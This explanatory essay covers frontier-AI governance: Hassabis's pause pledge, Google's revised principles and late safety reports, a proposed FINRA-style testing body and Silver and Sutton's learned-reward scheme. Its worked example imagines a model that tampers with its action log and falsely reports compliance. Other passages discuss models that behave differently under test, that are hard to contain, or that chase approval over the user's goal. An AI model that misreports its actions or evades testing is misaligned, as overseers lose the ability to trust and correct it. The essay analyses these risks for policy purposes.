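An international body might also take too long to set up. The IAEA was founded twelve years after the first atomic bombs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed eleven years later. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that he expected AGI around 2030, give or take a year. On that estimate, negotiators who began in June 2026 would have about four years before AGI arrived, unless governments first agreed to slow its development.

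### What the promise is worth

Robert Wright, who writes the Nonzero newsletter, named Hassabis as the AI leader he would most trust with the planet's future. But he called Hassabis's Davos answer "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon.

Conditional promises can still be useful, and arms-control treaties depend on them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, once the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries had ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries, and it has never come into force because several of them have not ratified it. Hassabis's condition at Davos resembles the test-ban treaty's but is stricter, whereas in Paris he had spoken of *most* nations.

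A more useful promise would say which laboratories must join, how long the pause would last and who would check it. Hassabis has said there are five or six other leaders in the field besides the Chinese laboratories, so the list need not be long. Semafor reported that he moved some way towards this in July 2026, when he raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown between frontier laboratories.

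His Davos answer also fits badly with his talk of a prisoners' dilemma. By the scores above, a laboratory whose rivals had all paused would do best to carry on. If Hassabis meant what he told Chang, he must think it is better to be careful along with everyone else than to win a careless race. That is reasonable, because a catastrophe would hit the winner too.

If each 4 in the table is replaced with a 2 to allow for that, being careful becomes the best choice for any laboratory that expects its rival to be careful, while being fast is still best against a fast rival. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A promise to pause if others do is believable in such a game because keeping it is in the laboratory's own interest, and the laboratories mainly need a way to see what the others are doing. Hassabis's remark at Stanford that nobody wants a catastrophe fits this version better. But any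 company head who thinks the danger is slight would still see a 4 where Hassabis sees a 2.

If Hassabis is serious about the promise, he should be helping to bring the condition about, or at least not making it harder to meet. He has done something to help. Advisers to Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister in 2023, told Mallaby that Hassabis had suggested an international discussion of AI safety that included China. Britain held the Bletchley Park summit that November, and China attended. Hassabis never mentioned his suggestion to Mallaby.

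Hassabis's "I think so" did not bind Google. He ran a subsidiary whose parent company could overrule him, and he has not run it day to day since August 2026. The condition for a pause has also not been met. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) sees a chance for Britain to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to lead on global guardrails, but only if the United States and China take part.

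### Warning of a race while running in it

Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours, and his account is sympathetic but damaging. Mallaby told Goldsmith that Hassabis is leading one of the major laboratories and "racing as fast as he can". The laboratory also releases open-weight models, which Hassabis's own analysis implies are dangerous because nobody can control them once they are released. Mallaby called this a contradiction that "you could call even hypocrisy".

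According to Mallaby, Hassabis and Legg first bonded over a safety lecture in which Legg predicted that by about 2030 AI systems would be cleverer than humans and might start to threaten them. When they sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, the conditions included a ban on military use and an ethics committee independent of Google's corporate leadership. Google "kind of reneged", in Mallaby's words. From 2016 to 2019, Hassabis fought in secret for an independent safety board, an effort called Project Mario. He failed, and no such board exists. Mallaby learned of the project through leaks, and DeepMind's general counsel tried to tell him he wasn't allowed to publish it.

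Google also dropped the military condition. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that on 4 February 2025 the company removed from its AI principles a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which had included weapons. The same revision removed a promise not to use AI for surveillance, according to Fortune (2025). Pichai had first set out these promises in 2018. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reports that Google now sells its services, including DeepMind's AI, to armed forces including those of the United States and Israel. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes spending several months asking many senior people to help preserve a commitment against "killer robots", nearly all of whom declined.

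In Google's *Responsible AI*, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". Asked about the change in Paris the following week, Hassabis said "our values and our intent has not changed" and that the benefits of any military use would have to substantially outweigh the risks, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025).

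Someone can consistently believe that democracies need military AI and that AGI needs international control. But Google's reason for revising its principles is awkward for Hassabis. He co-signed a post that cited the AI race to explain the revision, and just afterwards he warned in Paris that racing makes AI less safe. Rivals also have less reason to rely on a company's conditional promise if it has dropped an unconditional one when competition increased.

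The other case is closer to the subject of safety. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other companies promised governments that they would assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it. They also promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in the assessment. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a campaign group's account, and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, between them give this timeline for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

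- **25 March 2025:** Google made the model available free to anyone, under the label "experimental", and published nothing about safety testing.
- **9 April:** Google told Fortune that it had tested the model internally, but did not answer when the magazine asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had taken part.
- **16 April:** Google published a six-page safety summary that did not mention outside testing.
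- **28 April:** Google added a reference to external testers without naming them.
- **Late June:** A longer report appeared.

In August, members of parliaments across the United Kingdom wrote to Hassabis complaining of "a troubling breach of trust". PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 signatories, who asked him to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers for every release. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks by the Institute and other third parties. It did not say when those checks took place, but Google has separately said that it gave the Institute Gemini 2.5 only after the release on 25 March.

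The complaint about lateness is weaker than it sounds, because the companies had promised to assess risks before deployment but had not clearly promised to publish the assessment by then. Even PauseAI describes the late publication as a breach of the commitment's spirit. The complaint about outside testers is stronger, because Google had promised to explain whether governments were involved and declined to do so when a reporter asked directly.

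Nolan notes that Meta published a similarly thin report for its Llama 4 model, and that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Hassabis could fairly call this the race to the bottom he warns about, but Google could easily have named its testers without China's agreement.

In a general reply to the charge of racing, Hassabis told Mallaby that being part of Google's team gives him a seat at the table and lets him speak up for safety when it matters. Mallaby called this "a sort of flimsy scaffolding of reassurance for an alarmed world". But Mallaby also thinks that if Hassabis quit to become a professor, the race would go on and the world would be no safer. At a London event covered in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026), Hassabis spoke of a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI safely "over the line for humanity" mattered far more than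 the commercial race. Mallaby, sitting beside him, said he was very confident that Hassabis's values were good.

The critics could be right about everything even if Hassabis has good values. The argument about quitting is a decent defence against a demand for his resignation, but it would be more persuasive if staying had achieved more. The safety board never came about and the weapons pledge is gone. Hassabis prefers to work in private, so he may have had successes that outsiders don't know about and can't credit him for. The argument also doesn't excuse the choices he could make while staying in the job, such as when to publish a safety report and whether to release open weights.

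## Hassabis's 2026 proposal for a standards body that tests frontier models

On 14 July 2026, three weeks before he stepped down as chief executive, Hassabis proposed that the laboratories should no longer make some of these choices themselves. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he asked the United States to set up a standards body that would test the most capable models before release and could coordinate a slowdown if the danger grew. One government could start this alone, unlike a worldwide pause.

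Events in June help explain the timing of Hassabis's proposal. An executive order of 2 June asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). The arrangement was voluntary and gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026). Yet later that month the administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led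 global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026), an interview published with the essay, Hassabis called the crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call".

### The risks and the missing time

Hassabis lists the risks roughly in the order he expects them. Frontier models already cause cybersecurity problems, and nuclear and biological threats may soon follow. Later, people will need safeguards strong enough to keep control of self-improving AI agents, and unforeseen problems will arise along the way. He told Axios that today's cyber risks are "warning shots" and that within 18 months the same capabilities, and much more serious ones, could be in open-source models beyond any government's control. He also expects danger from the big laboratories' future models. The essay does not use the word "extinction", which was in the statement he signed three years earlier.

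He is confident that people can deal with the technical risks, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space" to do it properly. He says neither the field nor society is doing this, because companies and countries are racing each other and the technology is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. As at Davos, his confidence rests on human ingenuity, which would help less if the first serious failure were irreversible.

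Hassabis argues for "cautious optimism" on the grounds that nobody knows what will happen, even the experts disagree, and the stakes are very high, so the sensible course is to proceed with care. Those are good reasons for care, but someone who wanted a halt could start from the same premises. Hassabis favours proceeding because of the benefits he expects, including new drugs, clean energy, and a transformation perhaps ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast. A month earlier, though, he had said at Stanford that specialised systems could have supplied benefits while AGI took ten years longer to arrive. If so, going slowly would sacrifice less than the essay implies, and the most valuable thing his plan could do is provide more time before AGI arrives.

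### How FINRA works

Hassabis models his proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. It took its present form in 2007, under a 1938 law. Almost every firm that trades securities with the public must belong to it, and members' fees fund most of its work. FINRA writes rules of conduct, which generally need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's market regulator. Its examiners inspect firms' records, and it can fine, suspend or expel a firm. An expelled firm can no longer do business with the public, though it can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts.

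A private body is attractive for testing AI because it can pay experts more than a government department can, and it can change its tests quickly, without waiting for Congress. In the conversation published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis had asked for "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed", and FINRA is one existing model for this.

Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, likened the proposed body to a referee. FINRA fits that description because it monitors how brokers behave, but it does not test each share before investors may buy it. Hassabis's body would mainly test products. In this respect it is closer to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify the design of a new airliner before it carries passengers. Amodei has called for an FAA-style agency with the power to block unsafe models. The two men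 now agree that Washington should regulate them and differ mainly over who should hold the authority.

### The procedure

The essay sets out the following steps:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and fixes a threshold on them. A model that reaches the threshold counts as "Frontier-class" and its maker as a "Frontier Lab". All other models are exempt, including those from start-ups and universities that fall short of it.
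2. The body encourages Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, protect their computers, vet key staff and pay for enough safety research.
3. Laboratories voluntarily share each frontier model up to 30 days before release. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. Testers measure what the model can do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. With agents, they also look for signs of deception and attempts to get round safeguards. They check that the model's written reasoning is readable by humans and that AI-generated images carry a digital watermark.
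5. The body revises the tests often, perhaps every quarter. It consults the laboratories at first and later writes held-out tests of its own.
6. Once the procedure has proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass before its maker can deploy it in the American market.
7. Laboratories work with the body to fix critical faults that come to light after release. If the situation is serious enough, the body can tighten the whole scheme and coordinate a slowdown.

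A held-out test is one that developers never see. If they know the questions, they can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and its score then shows only how well it does on those questions. Suppose a model answers 190 of 200 published questions correctly but only 140 of 200 new ones of the same difficulty. The published score exaggerates its ability. With safety tests, the danger is that a model learns to behave well only in the situations the testers use.

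### Following one model through

Suppose a laboratory finishes training a model called Heron in January. Nobody outside the company has tested it, because the thresholds apply to what a finished model can do and the standards body has no say over training unless a slowdown is under way. From February to May, the company's engineers use Heron to write software, including software for building its successor. Hassabis would encourage good security and staff vetting during those months but would not require a test.

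Heron scores above the threshold, and the company plans to release it on 1 July. The company could send Heron to the testers on 1 June, but it could also wait until 28 June because Hassabis asks for *up to* 30 days. In the voluntary phase, it could also choose not to send Heron at all.

Suppose the testers get the full month and tell Heron to repair a program without touching the log that records its actions. Heron sometimes deletes entries from the log and then reports that it followed the instructions. In the voluntary phase, the testers can warn the company and the government, but the company may release Heron anyway. In the compulsory phase, Heron fails and the company cannot deploy it in the United States.

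After that, the company's engineers can still use Heron. They can also retrain it until it passes, which may end its dishonesty or only teach it to be honest in situations that resemble the test. The company could also offer Heron in other countries that haven't adopted the same rule.

The testers may also miss the fault. If Heron tampers with the log in one task out of 10,000 and they run 3,000 tasks, the chance that they see it at least once is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. If customers then gave Heron ten million tasks a day, it would tamper with the log about a thousand times daily. The company could withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it could not recall open weights that people had already downloaded. The calculation holds only if Heron acts the same way whether or not it detects a test, which MIRI doubts a dangerous system would do.

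The exemption for weaker models creates a further gap. Suppose that two years later, a small company builds Wren, which can do what Heron could. Hassabis wants the thresholds to keep pace with the field, so by then they may have risen well above Wren's score. Wren would then be exempt, although a model that can help someone make a virus is no less dangerous because better models exist. The body could avoid this by keeping a fixed threshold for each dangerous ability alongside the moving one for general ability. The moving threshold is useful because it spares small companies the cost of a review meant for the leaders.

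### The laboratories would pay their examiner

Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would have to hire excellent researchers and run large tests on expensive computers. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, two of whom have held senior AI posts in American government agencies, see a danger in industry funding. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they compare it to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

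The comparison with rating agencies is partly unfair to the plan. An issuer that disliked one agency's rating could try another, so each agency had a reason to be lenient. A laboratory would have only one standards body to go to, and a compulsory fee would stop it from withdrawing its money after a bad result, though it might be able to do so in the voluntary phase. FINRA also spreads its costs over some 3,000 firms, whereas only a handful of laboratories build frontier models. If six shared the bill equally, losing one would cost the body a sixth of its income.

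An independent board would help. In the essay, Hassabis says only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives, but he told Axios that he wanted a majority of independent members, including Turing Award winners. FINRA similarly requires public governors to outnumber those from the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that such a majority can fail through "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from the public's priorities. That risk seems serious in AI, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for a laboratory or used to.

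The three suggest that only neutral funders pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while the industry pays for shared testing equipment. Hassabis could accept this without giving up anything essential.

A government agency, which Amodei wants to do the testing, would still depend on the AI companies. The FAA relied on Boeing employees for much of its certification of the 737 Max, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

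### Voluntary at first

The first stage adds a specialist body to the June order but leaves laboratories just as free to refuse. Google showed how loosely a company can interpret a voluntary promise when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing a safety summary.

There is still a good argument for a trial period. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the science of testing frontier models is not settled. Leading models soon score close to full marks on a benchmark, published results often omit the uncertainty, and a certificate describes a system at one moment although its developers keep changing it. A bad compulsory test could block safe models and falsely reassure people about dangerous ones that pass.

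Laboratories would also have reasons to take part. Hassabis thinks they will want the frontier label, which he called "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". Fear is probably the stronger motive, because after June a company that refuses a review could face another export-control order.

The proposal's weakness is that the trial has no end date. Somebody has to judge when the tests are "effective and robust", and the laboratories that would then have to pass them will have helped write them. In October, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), Hassabis said he expected AGI in two to three years. If he is right, a two-year trial could last almost until AGI arrives. Congress could set a date on which passing the tests becomes compulsory unless the supervising agency finds them inadequate, so that the agency would have to justify any delay.

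Compelling developers to take part would probably require a new law. FINRA can shut a firm out of the market because Congress made membership compulsory, but in 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A standards body might likewise need a government agency to confirm its decision before it could keep a model off the market.

### An American body for a worldwide problem

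At Davos in January, Hassabis said that a pause by one country would be no use. By July he wanted the United States to go first in setting up a standards body. The two positions are compatible if the American body is only the beginning, and he does call it a "strong starting point" for shared international standards.

The standards body's influence abroad would come from the size of the American market. The rule could apply to any frontier-class model, open or closed, from any country, and foreign companies that wanted American customers would have to comply. It would work much less well for open-weight models, because criminals could still download an untested Chinese model even if the government forbade American firms to offer it. The body would therefore have the least power over the open-source models that Hassabis fears could carry dangerous capabilities within 18 months.

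In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which any country could join and which would probably be based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and an American body that American companies pay for looks a lot like what he warned about. Chinese laboratories are also unlikely to hand unreleased models to the US National Laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons, and American laboratories would presumably be just as reluctant to send theirs to Shanghai.

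The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan will be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry set international standards. But Mallaby told Chatham House that Europe will have to follow the American lead. Both predictions could be right, since European governments might adopt the tests but resent that they are American.

The best argument for starting in Washington is speed. An organisation open to every country would need those countries to agree first, while Hassabis thought the American one could be running within months. Other governments could then copy its methods without trusting the institution, but only the methods it published. Held-out tests have to stay secret, and some results would be secret too, because a list of what an unreleased model can attack is useful to an enemy. The body would also be a prime target for spies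 because it would have early access to every laboratory's models.

### The slowdown

A review of up to 30 days delays a release but doesn't stop work on the next model. Only a coordinated slowdown would give researchers the time that Hassabis says they need. He mentions it in a single clause, writing that the response could extend to "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He doesn't say who would decide, on what evidence, for how long, or how anyone would check.

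Semafor took this to mean a potentially mandated pause and mentioned it alongside "Plan A", a proposal from influential researchers for international collaboration and a coordinated delay. The wording also fits a milder arrangement in which the body helps willing companies coordinate.

Even that would be useful, because rivals who privately agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law, and a body under federal supervision might give them a lawful way to do it. It could also reassure each laboratory that its rivals are holding back too, as an assurance game requires. But to do that, it would have to know what the laboratories were developing, and under the plan it sees only what they are about to release.

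### Models that stay in the laboratory

Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. An unreleased model can do harm if a spy steals it, if it breaks out of the computers it runs on, or if engineers let it design its successor. The last of these leads to the self-improving systems on Hassabis's list of risks.

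The Bernard Madoff case shows the danger of this kind of gap. FINRA and its predecessor regularly inspected Madoff's brokerage firm, but he was running an enormous fraud from the firm's investment-advice business, which FINRA said it had no power to examine.

A compulsory test at release could even widen the gap, because the harder a model is to release, the more reason a company has to keep it in-house and sell what it produces, such as software or drug designs.

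Hassabis offers a partial answer. Better security and staff vetting would make theft less likely, and a slowdown in *development* would cover work inside the laboratory. He also says that the scheme could become stricter. An obvious extension would be to require a test as soon as a model crosses the frontier threshold, before its maker uses it widely inside the company. This would be harder to enforce than a test before release, because outsiders usually learn about internal use only if the company or an employee tells them. The body would need inspectors with access to the company's computers, and probably legal protection for staff who reported violations.

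### What governments and companies have done since

Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories before making the proposal. He told Axios that he was hearing "very positive" things from the administration and that the other laboratory heads agreed with the general direction. He hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

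Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind. Claims Journal reprinted the article as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had helped to draft the plan, and the regulator would answer to the SEC. *美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*, 华尔街见闻's summary of the same report, says that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. Officials also circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation of frontier laboratories, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

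The administration settled on a looser arrangement. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that on 29 September it announced an accord with the industry and an executive order on "super intelligence", and that the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, whose four points centre on independent audits and internal controls. The phrase "morally binding" in the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests that the accord has little legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new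 AI self-policing pact*, pointed to doubts about enforcement.

The accord is much weaker than the compulsory test that Hassabis wanted models to pass. But it could cover more models, because an auditor who examines a company's internal controls can ask about models the company never releases. Such audits are also closer to what FINRA does.

Hassabis has continued to press publicly for regulation. IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026) reports that on 1 December he endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for countries to manage the risks of AI together, and said that regulation and governance were very important. Two days later the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for the accord's four main goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) gives the end of December as the deadline for hiring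 outside safety auditors. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, it can pick a lenient one, as issuers could with the credit-rating agencies.

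## Silver and Sutton's proposal for rewards that users can adjust

Testers could discover that a model deletes entries from its log, but developers would still need a way to train one that doesn't. Silver and Sutton (2025) sketched one in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. An agent would earn reward for measured results in the world, such as a user's hours of sleep, and the user's reactions would gradually correct how those results determine the reward.

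Silver and Sutton wrote the paper, released in April 2025, as a chapter for *Designing an Intelligence*, a book George Konidaris is editing for MIT Press. The book was still forthcoming in spring 2026, according to *The Shape of the Ask*. Most of the chapter is about making agents more capable. The reward scheme takes up two paragraphs in eight pages, with no equations or experiments, and safety comes up near the end.

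### Why they think human data sets a ceiling

Language models learn mainly from text that people have written, and Silver and Sutton expect this approach to stop producing gains for two reasons. First, laboratories have used, or will soon use, most of the good material that could still improve a strong model. Second, human text contains only what people already know, so it can't include a theorem that nobody has thought of. They conclude that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman at many of the important ones.

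Human raters also limit how good a system can become, because they may give a better strategy a low rating if they don't see its value, just as experts first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake. Silver and Sutton make this objection to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training on people's ratings that Legg helped to develop.

Silver and Sutton want the agent to produce its own data by acting and seeing what happens, because the data then improves as the agent does. AlphaProof, for example, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more using software that checks proofs.

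Silver and Sutton claim only that imitation alone has a limit. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Silver and Sutton cite an early example from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek as support. If a language model trained this way does something no human has done, that is consistent with their claim, but it suggests that the "era of experience" may add to language models rather than replace them.

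Silver was still making the argument in September 2025, when he said in Heidelberg that giving a system human knowledge leaves open "the deepest question for AI", which is how a machine can teach itself to solve problems, according to Physics World (2025). His new company is pursuing the same idea.

### What an experiential agent would be like

Most chatbots in early 2025 answered a question and then began the next conversation almost from scratch. An experiential agent would learn from one long stream of experience, possibly lasting years. A health agent, for example, could follow someone's sleep, diet and activity for months and change its advice as trends emerged. Because an experiential agent would aim at long-term success, some of its steps might look useless or even harmful at the time. A Spanish tutor might set exercises that lower a student's marks this month but raise them next year,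 and anyone checking this month would have trouble telling that plan from bad teaching.

Besides conversing, the agent could use a computer through the same screens and buttons as a person, run code, steer a telescope, or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. Silver and Sutton distinguish "human-friendly" actions, such as using an ordinary app, which make it easier for the agent to work with the user, from "machine-friendly" ones, such as running code, which let it work by itself.

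Its rewards would be *grounded*, meaning that they come from measured consequences. Human raters usually judge an action before anyone has seen its results, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. An expert who approves of a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is supplying a grounded reward. Human opinion can therefore still be used, as long as people give it after the results are known. The chapter lists more than twenty other possible signals, including exam results, energy consumption, profit and likes. Likes show that a signal can come directly from the world and still be a poor guide to what is good for people.

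The agent would also be free to reason in non-human ways. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which Silver and Sutton think is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thought. They also worry that a system trained to copy human reasoning inherits human mistakes. One trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have relied on Newton's mechanics. People got past such ideas by running experiments, and an agent would have to do the same. It could build a *world model*, which predicts the results of its actions, such as how joining a gym would affect the user's heart rate, and correct the model whenever a prediction failed.

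This conflicts with Hassabis's plan for a standards body, whose testers would check that humans can read a model's reasoning. An agent that reasoned in a code of its own would fail that check, no matter how well it behaved.

Reinforcement learning had its main successes in games and simulators, where designers could state the reward precisely. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that these successes did not carry over to real life, where problems are open-ended and most possible rewards are hard to define. Someone has to choose the reward for an experiential agent.

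### "Reward is enough"

Silver and Sutton had once treated that decision as much less important. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesised that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence and all its associated abilities. A squirrel that only has to avoid hunger must still recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff rivals who might steal them. They imagined an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery and set up a pebble-collecting corporation. They therefore suggested that intelligence could emerge under many different rewards if the environment was rich enough, but they called this a conjecture and did not guarantee how quickly an agent would learn.

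The pebble collector is alarming from a safety standpoint because it has the abilities of a large company and pursues only pebbles. This is close to what MIRI fears.

In February 2022, Silver sounded relaxed about which reward an AI is given. In a podcast interview transcribed in *DeepMind* (2022), he said that "maybe we can put almost any reward into the system" and amazing things would happen. He thought it was fine for different AIs to have different goals, such as controlling satellites, sailing boats or winning at chess. By 2025, he and Sutton accepted that a single reward signal does not seem to produce a general-purpose AI that people can steer reliably. They had asked in 2021 what would make an agent intelligent, and were now also asking what would make it do as its user wants.

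Critics had already objected to relying on one number. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that a single reward can't deal properly with conflicting objectives, and that training a powerful agent on one makes harmful outcomes much more likely. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) repeats the complaint that one number is too simple. A single number can combine several objectives by giving each a weight, as Silver and colleagues noted in 2021, but somebody has to find the right weights.

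Knowing that the right weights exist does not help either. Sutton had long maintained that anything people mean by a goal amounts to maximising the total of some reward, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions under which this is true. Even when those conditions hold, a designer still has to discover which reward expresses the goal.

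### How the two levels fit together

Silver and Sutton propose a reward that depends on the user's goal. A neural network would take in what the user has said and what the agent has measured, and output a single number as the reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps if the user wanted to get fitter, or use exam results if the user wanted to learn Spanish. The user would give feedback along the way, such as how satisfied they were, and training would adjust the network accordingly.

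They call this a *bi-level optimisation*. The chapter explains it only in words, but in the field's usual notation it comes to something like this:

Lower level: π_φ = the policy π that maximises E[ r_φ(x₀) + γ·r_φ(x₁) + γ²·r_φ(x₂) + … ]

Upper level: φ* = the φ that maximises E[ F(π_φ) ]

- φ (phi) stands for all the adjustable numbers inside the reward network, and r_φ is the reward function they produce.
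- x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are what the agent has measured, and what the user has told it, by each moment.
- γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less. It was 0.9 in the example of the robot in the corridor.
- F is the user's feedback on what the policy does.
- E means the average over everything that might happen.

The lower level is ordinary reinforcement learning, which the corridor robot could have used to find its dock. The upper level searches for the reward function that leaves the user most satisfied when the lower level learns from it.

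The lower level gets far more data than the upper level. A fitness tracker that takes a reading every minute produces 10,080 readings a week, while the user might give one rating. Silver and Sutton hope that "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning".

Taken literally, the formula would require training a new policy for every possible φ, which would take too much computation. A practical algorithm alternates between the levels by improving the policy for a while under the current reward, adjusting φ slightly based on the feedback, and then repeating both steps.

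Reinforcement learning from human feedback already has this two-level structure, as Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) describe in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*. In their version, the upper level adjusts the reward function until it predicts which of two behaviours a person will prefer. Silver and Sutton would base the reward on measurements of the world, whereas today's systems mostly use an opinion about a proposed answer. They would also ask for the person's opinion after the results were known.

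They also describe the purpose of the upper level differently, which could matter a lot. A reward function that only has to predict people's preferences can be accurate whether they are pleased or furious. Silver and Sutton's upper level is meant to raise the feedback. In a footnote, they write that one may view the user's feedback as a single reward forming the agent's overall objective. The agent would then construct r_φ for itself as an intrinsic reward, which is useful because pursuing it leads to good feedback. If so, the user's sleep is only a means to the user's approval, and a clever agent might find other ways to get that approval.

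### A fitness example

In this illustration of the scheme, which uses invented numbers, a user asks an agent to improve their fitness, and the agent considers two daily plans.

| | Steps (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Reward for steps alone | Reward after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 8 | 7.5 | 8 | 8.3 |
| **Plan B** | 20 | 5.5 | 20 | 7.5 |

At first the reward counts only steps, so B scores 20 and A scores 8, and the agent starts waking the user before dawn for long walks. After a few days the exhausted user complains, and the upper level changes the weights to 0.1 for each thousand steps and 1 for each hour of sleep. A now scores 0.1 × 8 + 1 × 7.5 = 8.3, and B scores 0.1 × 20 + 1 × 5.5 = 7.5, so the agent switches to A.

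To turn a complaint into new weights, a developer could use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that Saxena and colleagues also use. It gives the probability that a person prefers one option to another:

P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

With a reward for steps alone, the formula gives a probability of about six in a million that the user prefers A. The user does prefer A, so the weights must be badly wrong. The new weights raise the probability to about 69 per cent. Training adjusts φ to make the user's actual preferences more probable.

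One complaint isn't enough to determine the weights, because A beats B whenever an hour of sleep counts for more than six thousand steps, and many weights satisfy that condition. Suppose the agent then proposes plan C, in which the user sleeps for 9.5 hours and takes only a thousand steps. C scores 0.1 + 9.5 = 9.6 and beats both A and B. The user complains again, this time about spending too long in bed.

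No pair of positive weights can fix this. A beats C only if an hour of sleep counts for *less* than three and a half thousand steps, which contradicts the earlier condition. The reward function needs a different shape. If it stops counting sleep after eight hours, C drops to 8.1 and A wins again with 8.3. Silver and Sutton have good reason to suggest a neural network, because it can learn this kind of cutoff and a list of fixed weights can't.

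The process worked here because each mistake gave the user only a few bad days and the agent did nothing to stop the user from complaining.

### Experiments with learned rewards

Silver had helped to build a two-level system some years before, described in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019). The team wanted a computer to learn the reward function because people so often get it slightly wrong, and they cited the boat-race researchers on how bad the results can be.

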